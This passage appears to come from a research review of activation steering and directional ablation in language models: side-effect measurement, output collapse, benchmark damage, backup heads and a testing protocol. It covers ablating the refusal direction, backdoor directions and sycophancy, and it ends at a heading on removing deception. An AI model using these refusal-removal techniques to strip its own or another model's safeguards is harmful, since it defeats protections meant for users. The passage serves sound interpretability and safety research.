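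Even a test that makes the model write can miss collapse if it uses the wrong prompts. Under the standard edit, Gemma-2-9B collapsed on half of the harmful requests, the kind of input the edit was designed for. Yet its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that it had to work through in writing, fell only from 84% to 83%, and its answers to ordinary instructions were about as good as before. A researcher who measured the collapse rate C(s) only on benign text would call this edit harmless, so C(s) also has to be measured on prompts that elicit the target behaviour.

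The rewrite rate also has a weakness, because some models' answers change easily whatever the edit. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, all three versions rewrote about 60% of answers. The random-direction control in *Centered Ablation* left the success rate near its original level and caused no collapse. But the paper gives no rewrite rate for this control, so it is unclear how much rewriting any edit of that kind would cause.

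### Two broad test suites

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more of what an edit might damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 ways of changing the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of the methods alter activations, and the rest use prompting or fine-tuning. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers, and was tested on up to 500 concepts. Because this tests adding content, the results on damage are more likely to apply to removal than the results on success are.

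At each strength, Yang and colleagues measured eleven side effects:

| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Writing | Relevance to the instruction; fluency |
| Capability | MMLU; SuperGLUE (language understanding); MATH (mathematics problems, at the easiest level); IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) |
| Reliability and safety | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions); BBQ (social bias), scored separately for ambiguous and clear questions; compliance with harmful requests; refusal of harmless ones |

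They divided each loss by the width of its scale and averaged the results:

composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (loss on measure j / range of measure j)

A composite of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by a tenth of their range on average. On Gemma-2-9B, one of the best activation methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a two-point scale, with a composite of 0.12. Some activation methods expressed the concept more strongly than a plain prompt could, but on both models, any method that did so also caused more side effects.

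The result does not depend much on weighting the measures equally. In more than 99.8% of a million random sets of weights, no other method beat the prompt on both success and side effects for either model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore reach a different conclusion.

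An average of eleven measures is a poor basis for a damage threshold. If one measure fell by 55% of its range and the other ten stayed the same, the composite would be only 0.05. An improvement on one measure can also cancel a loss on another. It is safer to base the threshold on the worst measure, as the rule from *How Far Can You Steer?* does. All the measures are needed because one can't substitute for the others. Yang and colleagues found that methods ranked differently on different measures. A method's ranking on refusal of harmless requests had a weak or negative correlation with its ranking on most of the rest.

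On Gemma-2-2B, several weak edits raised MMLU accuracy above that of the unedited model. The gains vanished or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the direction, which would not have happened if any small disturbance helped. The pattern fits a loss curve with a linear term. A researcher who tests only strong edits would miss the range in which the edit does no damage.

The damage also depends on the language of the prompts. Yang and colleagues set each method's strength using English prompts, then tested it at that strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with a difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 points in English and by the same amount in the other languages. But it lowered relevance by 0.27 points in English and by 0.61 points in the other languages. Of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect, 11 reduced relevance more outside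 English. If removal behaves the same way, an English test will overstate the usable range in other languages, because the damage threshold will be lower there while the suppression threshold stays the same.

A wider survey of behaviour comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards one behaviour at a time, and a judge model scored every answer on 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. Each direction ran at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt at each strength. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores and calculated

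side effect = slope of the line × width of the range of strengths

After correction for testing thousands of pairs, 33% to 50% of pairs showed an effect, depending on the model. On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control, steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the effects.

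These side effects appeared in text that had not collapsed. Ong and colleagues limited the strengths so that an answer's perplexity under the unedited model rose by no more than 20% and its content did not become too repetitive, although three directions on Gemma-3-4B were later found to exceed the limit. A model can therefore have a collapse rate of zero and still show dozens of off-target effects.

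A single pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the effects. Many of the effects are not damage in any ordinary sense, because whether a longer answer is better depends on whether the user wanted an explanation or a short answer. Researchers can count such a change as damage only if they have decided beforehand what the model is for.

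The angle between two steering directions does not reliably predict side effects, because it is the same whichever behaviour the researcher steers, while the effects may differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation. Ong and colleagues did better with a forecast based on the unedited model's activations. For the tenth of side effects that the forecast ranked as largest, it predicted the direction of change correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Researchers can use the forecast to decide which side effects to test first, but it is too unreliable to replace the tests.

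The scores may not be fully reliable. A second judge from a different model family ranked the answers almost identically to the main judge, with a correlation of 0.93. One of the researchers also rated answers, but these ratings met the agreed standard of a 0.70 correlation with the main judge on only 4 of 15 behaviours. With 20 answers per behaviour these correlations are rough, but the contrast suggests that the two models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

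### Changes in judgement and safety

Benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, so they cannot measure a change in a model's leanings on questions where no answer is reliably right. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) uses such questions to compare a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model, each with about 30 billion parameters, with versions from which a third party had removed the refusal direction. Each model read the same analysts' notes and predicted whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The test covered 60 shares over 18 weeks, with five samples per model for each share and week, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The unedited models never refused, so there were no refusals for the edit to remove.

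The edited models predicted a rise in share prices more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. No version of either model beat buying and holding the shares, so a test of forecasting skill would have missed the increase in optimism.

The market's rise over the period cannot explain the gap, because both versions of each model saw the same information and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. A general loss of ability is also an unlikely cause. Every answer was in the required format, and the only notable decline was in how often Gemma named a specific event that would change its mind, which fell from 95% of answers to 85%. However, Fafuła did not run standard benchmarks, so the study does not establish that capability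 scores stayed level. It also has no random-direction control, so it cannot rule out that a different weight change of the same size would have made the models just as optimistic.

A model's safety can also change unintentionally. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering six models towards traits with no obvious link to refusal changed how often they gave harmful answers. A developer who edits out sycophancy, for example, should therefore repeat the model's safety tests as well as its capability tests.

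### A protocol

One procedure can combine the precautions in these studies. Its final step is a proposal, because the studies give no intervals for the two thresholds or for their order.

1. Fix the definitions before seeing any results. These include the level β, a tolerance for each measure of performance, the strengths, the judges and the off-target effects that will count as damage. A small pilot on separate prompts helps to check that the measures work. Fafuła registered a cut-off for low confidence in advance, but no more than 0.2% of any model's decisions fell below it, so it could detect almost nothing.

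2. Change nothing except the edit. The prompts must match token for token, and so must the numerical precision and the sampling settings. Fafuła had to discard his first run of the edited Gemma model because it came with an older formatting template that garbled the instructions. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed in different ways, and its main finding did not survive a clean comparison.

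3. Sweep the full range of strengths. The sweep should start at zero, include weak edits and continue until the model has crossed both thresholds or collapsed completely. Extra strengths near each crossing are worth the cost. In *Centered Ablation*, the collapse rate on Gemma-2-9B had already reached 20% at three quarters of full strength, so a test at half and full strength alone would have left the onset uncertain.

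4. Repeat the sweep along several random directions. For additive steering, the random vector should have the same length as the real one. For directional ablation, one way to make the comparison even is to calculate the amount that the real edit would subtract and subtract it along a random unit vector w instead:

   h′ = h − s(h·u)w

   This changes each activation by the same distance as the real edit.

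5. Sort every answer into one of three groups: fluent with the target behaviour, fluent without it, or collapsed. At least two judges from different model families should score the answers, and people should read a sample that includes collapsed text. The collapse rate should cover both benign prompts and prompts that elicit the target behaviour.

6. Measure damage with multiple-choice and free-form tests. A reasonable set includes perplexity on benign text, a benchmark such as MMLU, written answers compared with the unedited model's in both orders, and a few off-target behaviours, safety among them. The damage threshold is the lowest strength at which any of these measures exceeds its tolerance.

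7. Use held-out prompts for the final measurement. One set of prompts serves to estimate the direction, another to choose the layer and the strength, and a third to report the results. Choosing the best of many strengths on the test prompts rewards luck. The third set should also include the kinds of input that users will send, such as other languages.

8. Put confidence intervals on both thresholds and on their order. A bootstrap can supply all three. The researcher draws a new sample of prompts, with replacement, from the original set and keeps each prompt's answers at every strength together. From this sample the researcher recalculates both curves and both thresholds, and then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each threshold gives its interval. The share of samples in which s_C is below s_B measures the support for "damage came first".

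Which threshold a sample reaches first, suppression or damage, needs its own calculation, because the intervals for the two thresholds can overlap slightly even when the order is clear. A sample that reaches the damage threshold but never the suppression threshold counts as damage first, and one that reaches neither counts as undecided. Estimating the direction from newly drawn examples each time would also capture the uncertainty in the direction. *Centered Ablation* used six such draws, whereas the intervals from Yang and colleagues reflect only the choice of concepts.

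The number of prompts limits how strict the definitions can be. With 240 prompts, an observed rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be nearly 8%. If none of 100 answers collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 3%. For MMLU, the margin depends on how many answers the edit changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If it changes 4% of 1,000 answers in this way, the margin on the difference in scores is about 1.2 points, so 1,000 questions are too few for a tolerance of 1 point.

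## Why ablation damages ordinary text

Directional ablation changes only activations that have a component along the chosen direction. In some models, activations cluster around a shared mean that is far from the origin. If this mean has a component along the chosen direction, so do nearly all activations, and ablation changes them even when the text is benign.

A difference in means can easily overlap with the shared mean. If activations for the target behaviour extend further along the shared mean than benign ones do, or less far, part of the difference will lie along that mean.

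### The overlap in two dimensions

Take an invented model whose activations have two dimensions. The average activation is (10, 0) on benign text and (12, 3) on text that shows the target behaviour. The difference is (2, 3), which has length √13, so the direction is

u = (2, 3)/√13 ≈ (0.55, 0.83)

The overlap is the size of the cosine between u and the benign mean, which is 0.55 here. The benign mean therefore has a component of 5.55 along u, more than half its length of 10. Full ablation subtracts it:

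(10, 0) − 5.55u ≈ (6.9, −4.6)

The target mean has a component of 9.15 along u, and ablation moves it to (6.9, −4.6) as well. The edit removes the difference between the two averages by moving both to a point where neither was before. The rest of the model learned to work with benign activations near (10, 0) and now receives them near (6.9, −4.6).

A weaker edit does not improve this trade-off. At strength s, the benign mean moves by 5.55s and the target mean by 9.15s, so the benign mean moves 61% as far as the target mean at every strength.

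*Centered Ablation* addresses this by removing the shared part from the direction before ablating it. In the example, this leaves (0, 1). The benign mean has no component along (0, 1) and does not move, while the target mean moves from (12, 3) to (12, 0). Kim and colleagues corrected their backdoor direction in much the same way. After the corrected ablation, the two means still differ by 2 along the first axis, so a behaviour that depends on that difference could survive. In general, the corrected direction keeps a fraction √(1 − overlap²) of the original separation, which is 83% in the example.

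Another remedy keeps u but subtracts only the amount by which an activation's component along u exceeds the benign average of 5.55. This also leaves (10, 0) unchanged. However, benign activations vary in how far they extend along the shared mean, and this remedy changes the ones that differ from the average. It moves a benign activation at (11, 0) to about (10.7, −0.5), whereas ablating (0, 1) leaves it unchanged.

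### The exact effect at the last layer

After the last layer, the effect of ablation on the output has an exact formula. The model turns the final activation h into a score for each token in its vocabulary. It rescales h to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix W:

scores(h) = √d · W h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of entries in h, and W includes a fixed gain for each entry. Ablation replaces h with h − s(h·u)u. Multiplying by W keeps the two terms separate, so

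scores after ablation = τ · [ scores(h) − s·√d·κ·f ]

with κ = h·u/‖h‖ and f = W u. The number τ is positive and corrects for the change in the activation's length. It multiplies every score equally, so it never changes which token scores highest. For a model that always picks the highest-scoring token, ablation therefore amounts to adding a bias to the scores.

*Centered Ablation* names the two parts of this bias. The footprint f is a fixed list with one number per token, and it determines which tokens gain or lose. The gate κ is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction, and it determines how large the bias is for a given input. The strength and the footprint are the same for every input, so only a small gate can protect benign text. Averaged over benign text, the size of the gate is

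average benign gate = overlap × average cosine between a benign activation and the shared mean

Directional ablation spares benign text only if this product is close to zero.

For the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B, the average gate was 0.68 on harmful prompts and 0.44 on benign ones, so benign prompts received about 65% of the bias intended for harmful prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B the averages were 0.53 and −0.02, so benign prompts received almost none. In Llama-3.1-8B they were 0.43 and −0.21, so on benign prompts the edit raised the scores of the tokens it lowered on harmful ones, by about half as much.

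The researchers checked the formula by predicting the first token of each answer from stored activations. The prediction matched the running model's output on 96.1% of prompts across eight models, but on only 82.1% for Gemma-2-9B.

They then counted how many of 100 answers to ordinary instructions each edit rewrote:

| Model | Overlap | Rewritten, standard edit | Rewritten, corrected edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
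| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 30.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 35.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 67.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 45.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 44.2% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 73.2% | 32.8% |

For comparison, a random direction in Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, would typically have an overlap of about 0.02.

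The models with the largest overlaps gained most from the correction, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence for the overlap argument, particularly because the researchers recorded the overlaps of five models before those models generated any text. The exact size of the correlation is uncertain because there were only eight models.

The figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B show that overlap explains only part of the rewriting. The correction preserves the average benign activation, but individual activations still have components along the corrected direction. The table measures how much the answers changed more than how much they worsened, since most rewritten answers were about as good as the originals.

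The remedy that keeps u did worse on benign text, as the example suggests. On the three models with the largest overlaps, the share of answers it changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with the corrected direction. It also caused the study's one clear loss of quality, on Gemma-2-9B.

### When the bias causes collapse

A bias matters only in comparison with the scores it competes against. If the model prefers one token to the next by 10 points, a bias of 1 point changes nothing. The collapse index compares the two:

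collapse index = s·√d·|κ|·(spread of the footprint) / (spread of the model's own scores)

Each spread is a standard deviation across the vocabulary. When the ratio of the bias's spread to the model's own is well below 1, the bias reorders a few tokens whose scores were already close. When the ratio is above 1, the bias outweighs the model's own preferences, so the model picks the same few tokens at every step and the text becomes repetitive. In Gemma-2-9B, the favoured tokens included fragments such as "AnchorStyles" and "EconPapers", which don't belong in an ordinary answer.

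*Centered Ablation* computed the index for 144 combinations of model, edit and set of example prompts. Only six exceeded 1, all of them using the standard edit on Gemma-2-9B. Those six had an average index of 1.03, and 49.8% of their outputs collapsed. In the other 138, the index was at most 0.90 and the average collapse rate was 0.6%. The researchers concluded that collapse begins somewhere between 0.90 and 1.03.

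That threshold is less sharp than it sounds, because it depends on a single model. The index is proportional to strength, so on Gemma-2-9B it was about 0.77 at three quarters of full strength, where 20% of outputs had already collapsed. Gemma-2-2B had a higher index of 0.90 at full strength, but only 1% of its outputs collapsed. Within Gemma-2-9B, the collapse rate rose steadily with the index and reached about half when the index was near 1. A steady rise is expected if each prompt has its own index and some prompts cross the threshold before others. An average index near 1 is a good warning of collapse, but text can also collapse at lower values.

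The index also helps explain why Gemma-2-9B collapsed on harmful prompts but still wrote good answers to ordinary instructions. On benign prompts the average index was 0.56. If the index kept growing in proportion to strength, it would reach 1 at a strength of about 1.8, and ordinary answers would probably be collapsing by then too.

### Behaviours without a clean direction

Correcting the direction helps only if what remains still separates the behaviour from benign text. The formula sets a limit here. For a given direction,

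bias on target text / bias on benign text = gate on target text / gate on benign text

Strengthening a single-direction ablation increases the bias on benign text and the bias on the target behaviour by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. If every direction with a small gate on benign text also has a small gate on the target behaviour, single-direction ablation cannot remove the behaviour cleanly at any strength.

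This limit would not apply to a direction completely absent from benign text, because researchers could raise the strength to any level without affecting that text. None of the eight models had such a direction for refusal. Even after the correction, the gate varied between benign prompts with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.09.

The researchers tested the limit on emotions in stories. They collected stories that conveyed happiness, sadness, anger or fear without naming the emotion, and took the difference in average activations between one emotion's stories and those for the other three. Before generating any text, they calculated how often full ablation along the corrected direction would change the model's top-scoring token. Ablating refusal would change the first token of the answer on 70% to 97% of harmful prompts, but ablating an emotion would change only 5% to 15% of tokens in that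 emotion's own stories. Ablating an emotion was also not very selective. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the happiness direction would change 10.6% of tokens in happy stories and 7.5% in the others.

The edit therefore had little effect at full strength, and the researchers raised it further. The results for the corrected edit, averaged over three models and over happiness, sadness and fear, were:

| Strength | Change in emotion words | Change in stories judged to show the emotion |
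|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −24% | −3.6 points |
| 2 | −43% | −10.8 points |
| 3 | −60% | −19.2 points |

At a strength of 3, the edit also changed between 53% and 62% of answers to unrelated instructions. The edit reverses activations along the direction at this strength, yet most of the emotional stories stayed emotional. The judge, which made many mistakes, had found the intended emotion in 57% to 93% of the unedited stories, and that share fell by 19 points.

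A plausible reason is that a story conveys an emotion through events and descriptions spread over hundreds of tokens, while the first words of an answer largely settle whether it is a refusal. The direction for an emotion mostly captured its vocabulary. In several models, the happiness direction most affected words such as "joyful" and "delighted", but a writer can describe a happy person without using those words.

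In every model, the anger direction mainly affected closing quotation marks, because the angry stories were full of shouted dialogue. Ablating it removed the dialogue, but the stories expressed anger in the narration instead. At a strength of 3, the judge labelled 75% of Llama-3.1-8B's stories angry, the same share as before ablation. Qwen2.5-7B's use of angry words rose from 1.56 to 2.51 per hundred.

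All these results come from eight models with at most 9 billion parameters, and from edits after the last layer. The exact formula holds only for edits at that point, because the effects of an earlier edit pass through attention heads and MLPs before they reach the scores. The overlap argument applies at any layer where activations share a large mean, but at earlier layers the damage depends on what later layers do with the shifted activations. The limit applies to editing one direction at a time, and an edit that combined several might do better.

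### Directions that cost more to disturb

The overlap determines how far ablation moves a benign activation. The damage also depends on the direction of the move, because a model's output is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

Suppose a model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of one half each. Raising the score of "cat" by 0.2 and lowering that of "dog" by 0.2 changes their probabilities to about 60% and 40%. Making the same two changes to the scores of words with a probability of one in a million has almost no effect. For a small push at the last layer, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, express this cost as

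change in the output distribution ≈ ½ × variance of the changes in score

The variance weights each token by its original probability. The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For weak pushes, it grows with the square of the push's length, as the loss does in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, but the formula also shows that two pushes of equal length can produce very different divergences.

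Entesari and colleagues used the formula as a penalty while searching for steering vectors that would raise a model's score from a reward model. On 100 prompts with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, the vectors found with the penalty were 28% shorter than those found without it and caused 71% less KL divergence, while the average reward was slightly higher. If divergence depended only on squared length, it would have fallen by about 49%. The larger drop suggests that the penalised vectors also pointed in directions that cause less divergence at the same length, although the squared law is accurate only for small pushes and these were large. The experiment did not test removing a behaviour.

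Most edits act at earlier layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, calculate the cost there by tracing how a small change passes through the remaining layers to the output. The result is a matrix G, and the cost of a small change δ is

cost ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

If all directions mattered equally, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix. But in GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions that mattered was only 2% to 17% of the 768 available, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of 4,096, or fewer than about eight directions. The method used for these larger models kept only 50 directions, so it could not have found more than that, but the results were well below this limit.

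Suppose, as an invented example, that an edit has to lower x + y by 1, and that a change along y does nine times as much damage to performance on ordinary text as an equal change along x. An edit that treats the two alike lowers each by 0.5, and the damage is ½(0.25 + 9 × 0.25) = 1.25. Lowering x by 0.9 and y by 0.1 has the same effect on x + y, but the damage is ½(0.81 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.45. If the edit had to lower y alone, knowing this difference would not help, because the damage can be reduced only when the behaviour can be changed through a less damaging direction.

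Wang and colleagues tested this on small grammatical changes, such as making a model prefer "runs" to "run". They compared their method with a version that treated all directions as equally damaging, and matched the two for their effect on the verb. That version changed the probabilities of unrelated words more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. In the two larger models, their method's advantage was no longer significant about three quarters of the way through the layers, where the directions differed less in how damaging they were. A verb ending is a much narrower target than sycophancy or a backdoor, so the factors may be different for behaviours that developers want to remove.

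*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* uses an easier estimate of cost. Its method, COAST, rotates an activation h without changing its length until the cosine with the steering direction reaches a chosen value. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many activations x satisfy that condition. COAST looks for the one with the smallest

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. A direction counts as costly if ordinary text uses it often or strongly. The average includes the shared mean, so Σ also penalises moves along it. In the two-dimensional example, the benign mean alone adds a weight of 100 to the first axis and nothing to the second. Use is only a rough guide to sensitivity, though, since activations may vary a great deal along a direction that hardly affects the output.

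On Qwen2.5-14B, across steering methods and strengths, this damage measure had a correlation with accuracy below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker support than it appears, because stronger steering tends to both increase the damage measure and reduce accuracy. Almost any measure of an edit's size might correlate with accuracy in the same way.

COAST did far better than ordinary additive steering, with accuracy up to 20 points higher at the same steering success. A fairer test compares it with Slerp, which makes the shortest rotation to the same cosine and treats all directions alike. Across four models, COAST's average accuracy differed from Slerp's by −0.25, +0.33, −0.02 and +0.29 percentage points, and its steering success differed by between −0.7 and +2.1 points. With only 100 questions in each benchmark, gains this small are not convincing. Slerp also preserves the activation's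 length and makes smaller changes to activations that contain little of the direction, so these two precautions probably account for most of COAST's gain over additive steering. COAST took only one optimisation step from Slerp's solution, and a fuller search might have shown a larger benefit from its weighting of directions.

Weighting the direction by the same kind of average, taken over benign activations, did not help with ablation at the last layer either. *Centered Ablation* tested this in a simulation on Qwen2.5-7B. The weighted direction needed twice the strength to change as many target prompts, and it disturbed benign prompts at least as much. This is consistent with the smaller benefit that Wang and colleagues found in the later layers of their larger models.

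### Shared machinery or bad aim

Ablation can damage ordinary text for two reasons. The first is that the target behaviour may use the same heads, neurons or directions as normal skills, so removing it also impairs those skills. The second is that the edit may change parts of the activation that the behaviour does not need. This happens when the ablated direction overlaps with the shared mean, or when it does more damage than is necessary to remove the behaviour.

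Researchers could test these explanations by improving the ablated direction while holding the reduction in the target behaviour fixed. If the damage comes from an inaccurate direction, it should keep falling towards zero as the direction improves. If the behaviour and normal skills depend on some of the same mechanisms, the damage should level off above zero, and quite different methods, including fine-tuning, should cause similar damage.

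The two explanations also differ on where the damage should appear. If the behaviour shares machinery with related skills, ablation should harm those skills too. For example, removing the heads that carry a user's opinion might make a model less sycophantic but also worse at summarising what the user thinks. A badly aimed ablation can damage text unrelated to the behaviour, and measurements such as the overlap should predict how much.

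Gemma-2-9B collapsed mostly because the edit used an inaccurate direction. Correcting the direction almost eliminated the collapse without significantly changing the edit's success on its target, so that success did not require the damage. The link between overlap and rewritten answers also supports this explanation. The results from Wang and colleagues fit a mixture of two causes: an inaccurate direction, and machinery shared by the target behaviour and ordinary text. Going by the median factors, accounting for side effects avoided between 23% and 59% of the unrelated change. The rest could be due to shared machinery or to remaining inaccuracy in the direction.

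The emotion test is harder to interpret. Most of the emotion survived while unrelated answers changed, as we would expect if the model uses much the same machinery to write a sad story and a neutral one. But the anger direction was clearly a poor description of anger, and the others may have been poor too. Researchers cannot judge how precisely a direction targets a behaviour from how well it detects that behaviour. In *Centered Ablation*, the direction that best distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones was among the least effective to ablate, because it mainly affected tokens unrelated to refusing.

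It is therefore much easier to show that an edit was poorly targeted than to show that the behaviour and ordinary text depend on the same components. Finding another edit that reduces the behaviour equally with less damage proves that some of the damage was avoidable, but if an edit fails to do this, a different one might still work. The reductions must be equal because self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, can leave part of the behaviour in place. An edit may then seem less damaging only because it removed less of the behaviour.

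## Why the behaviour can survive the edit

A model often has several ways of producing the same output, so researchers can remove the part they targeted and still leave much of the behaviour. Suppressing the rest requires a stronger edit, so the suppression threshold moves closer to the damage threshold or beyond it.

### Backup components

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, finishes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in producing the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong one's. The margin averaged 2.57, and removing all three heads lowered it only to 2.29.

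Eight backup heads made up much of the difference, as their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held these heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. The backups had therefore offset about two thirds of the damage that removing the three main heads would otherwise have done, an effect called self-repair. The remaining margin of 1.7 suggests that other parts of the model also help supply the name.

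The more of the main heads the researchers removed, the more the backup heads contributed, while the contribution of randomly chosen heads did not increase. If edit strength is the number of heads removed, the behaviour curve therefore starts out nearly flat. It steepens once the backup heads are removed too, because removing both groups together had 1.9 times the summed effect of removing each separately.

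Backups are also hard to find in advance. The study of sycophancy described earlier ranked heads by ablating each one alone, and this can overlook a backup. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head on every measurement of single heads in the intact model. They instead ranked heads by

growth = (effect of removing the head once the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

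This ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so damage alone does not explain the high score. The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

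Self-repair raised the suppression threshold in this case, but removing the backups did little harm. Removing them along with the three main heads gave a KL divergence of 0.09 on unrelated text, compared with 0.24 for removing eight random heads instead. The harm would be greater for a behaviour whose backups also served other functions.

Facts can be even more redundant. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* that the number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested.

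### Compensation that was there all along

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that "backup" components do not switch on when another component fails. Deleting a component cannot test this, because it shows the model's response at only one signal strength, so the researchers varied the signal continuously.

They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. In every model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a chosen dose λ. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes the value it has for the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and carries no information about the answer. For a later unit in the network, they found that

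contribution to the verdict = own contribution + γλ

When γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight that always opposes the core neuron's signal, but less strongly as the signal weakens. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal in Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight went from lowering the verdict's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. A researcher who only deleted the core neuron would see a component that seemed to start compensating for the loss.

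Of 81 units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at ½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of a unit's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, though a gentle curve is still possible with only five doses. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers picked units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The study also covers only a one-word verdict, and compensation could work differently over a long answer.

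Gong and colleagues' results fit this account quite well. The backup heads already contributed to the margin in the intact model, and their contribution grew steadily as the main heads were removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also tested ten heads from the same GPT-2 circuit, and the seven that followed the linear law were all counterweights.

If the law holds, researchers can calculate how far compensation raises the suppression threshold. Let the strength be s = 1 − λ, so that s = 1 removes the core neuron's signal. In an invented example, a behaviour disappears when its margin falls by 3. Removing the signal would lower the margin by 4, but the counterweights restore 1.5, so each unit of strength lowers it by only 2.5. The suppression threshold therefore rises from 0.75 to 1.2. This kind of compensation does not prevent removal, but if damage grows with the square of the strength, removing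 the behaviour now does about 2.6 times as much damage.

The same framework explains why setting a neuron to zero can fail completely. Suppose a neuron has a value of 2 for a true statement and 4 for the paired false statement, so the neutral value is 3. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement moves it further from the false value and triples the signal for "true" (λ = 3). On the false statement, the same edit reverses the signal and triples it (λ = −3). An edit with the same nominal strength can therefore change the signal very differently on each prompt, and the behaviour may survive on some prompts while the edit overshoots on others.

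### A change of wording

An edit can also have a large visible effect without removing the behaviour it targets. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ablated 50 MLP neurons linked to refusal, or 0.014% of the total. The format of the answer changed on 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model complied with only three, each time with a disclaimer. The neurons controlled how the model phrased a refusal, and the decision to refuse depended on something else.

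A researcher who recognised refusals by their stock phrases would have concluded that the edit worked. This shortcut is reasonable in unedited models because, for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts, scores for the first token predicted whether the model would refuse. An edit that acts on the opening words can break this link, so researchers need to revalidate the measure on the edited model. Ablating the anger direction in *Centered Ablation* caused a similar problem.

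The effect also varied by model family. Ablation lowered the preference for opening with a refusal by 61% in a Qwen model but had no effect in Gemma. Liu and colleagues think a normalisation step after Gemma's MLP protects the behaviour from ablation. Gemma may therefore have no threshold at which this kind of edit suppresses the behaviour.

With sycophancy, the edit did change the substance of the model's answers. Before 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B were ablated, the model abandoned its answer over several turns of conversation on 11 of 30 questions. Afterwards it did so on none, though with only 30 questions the true rate could still be as high as 10%. The edit also suppressed the model's ability to correct false claims in a single turn. Doubling the activity of 10 of the neurons had the opposite effect, raising the rate of correction from 52% to 88% on 200 questions. The same neurons seem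 to help the model both reconsider its own answers and question the user's claims, so ablating them reduces both.

### Ten rounds of removing deception

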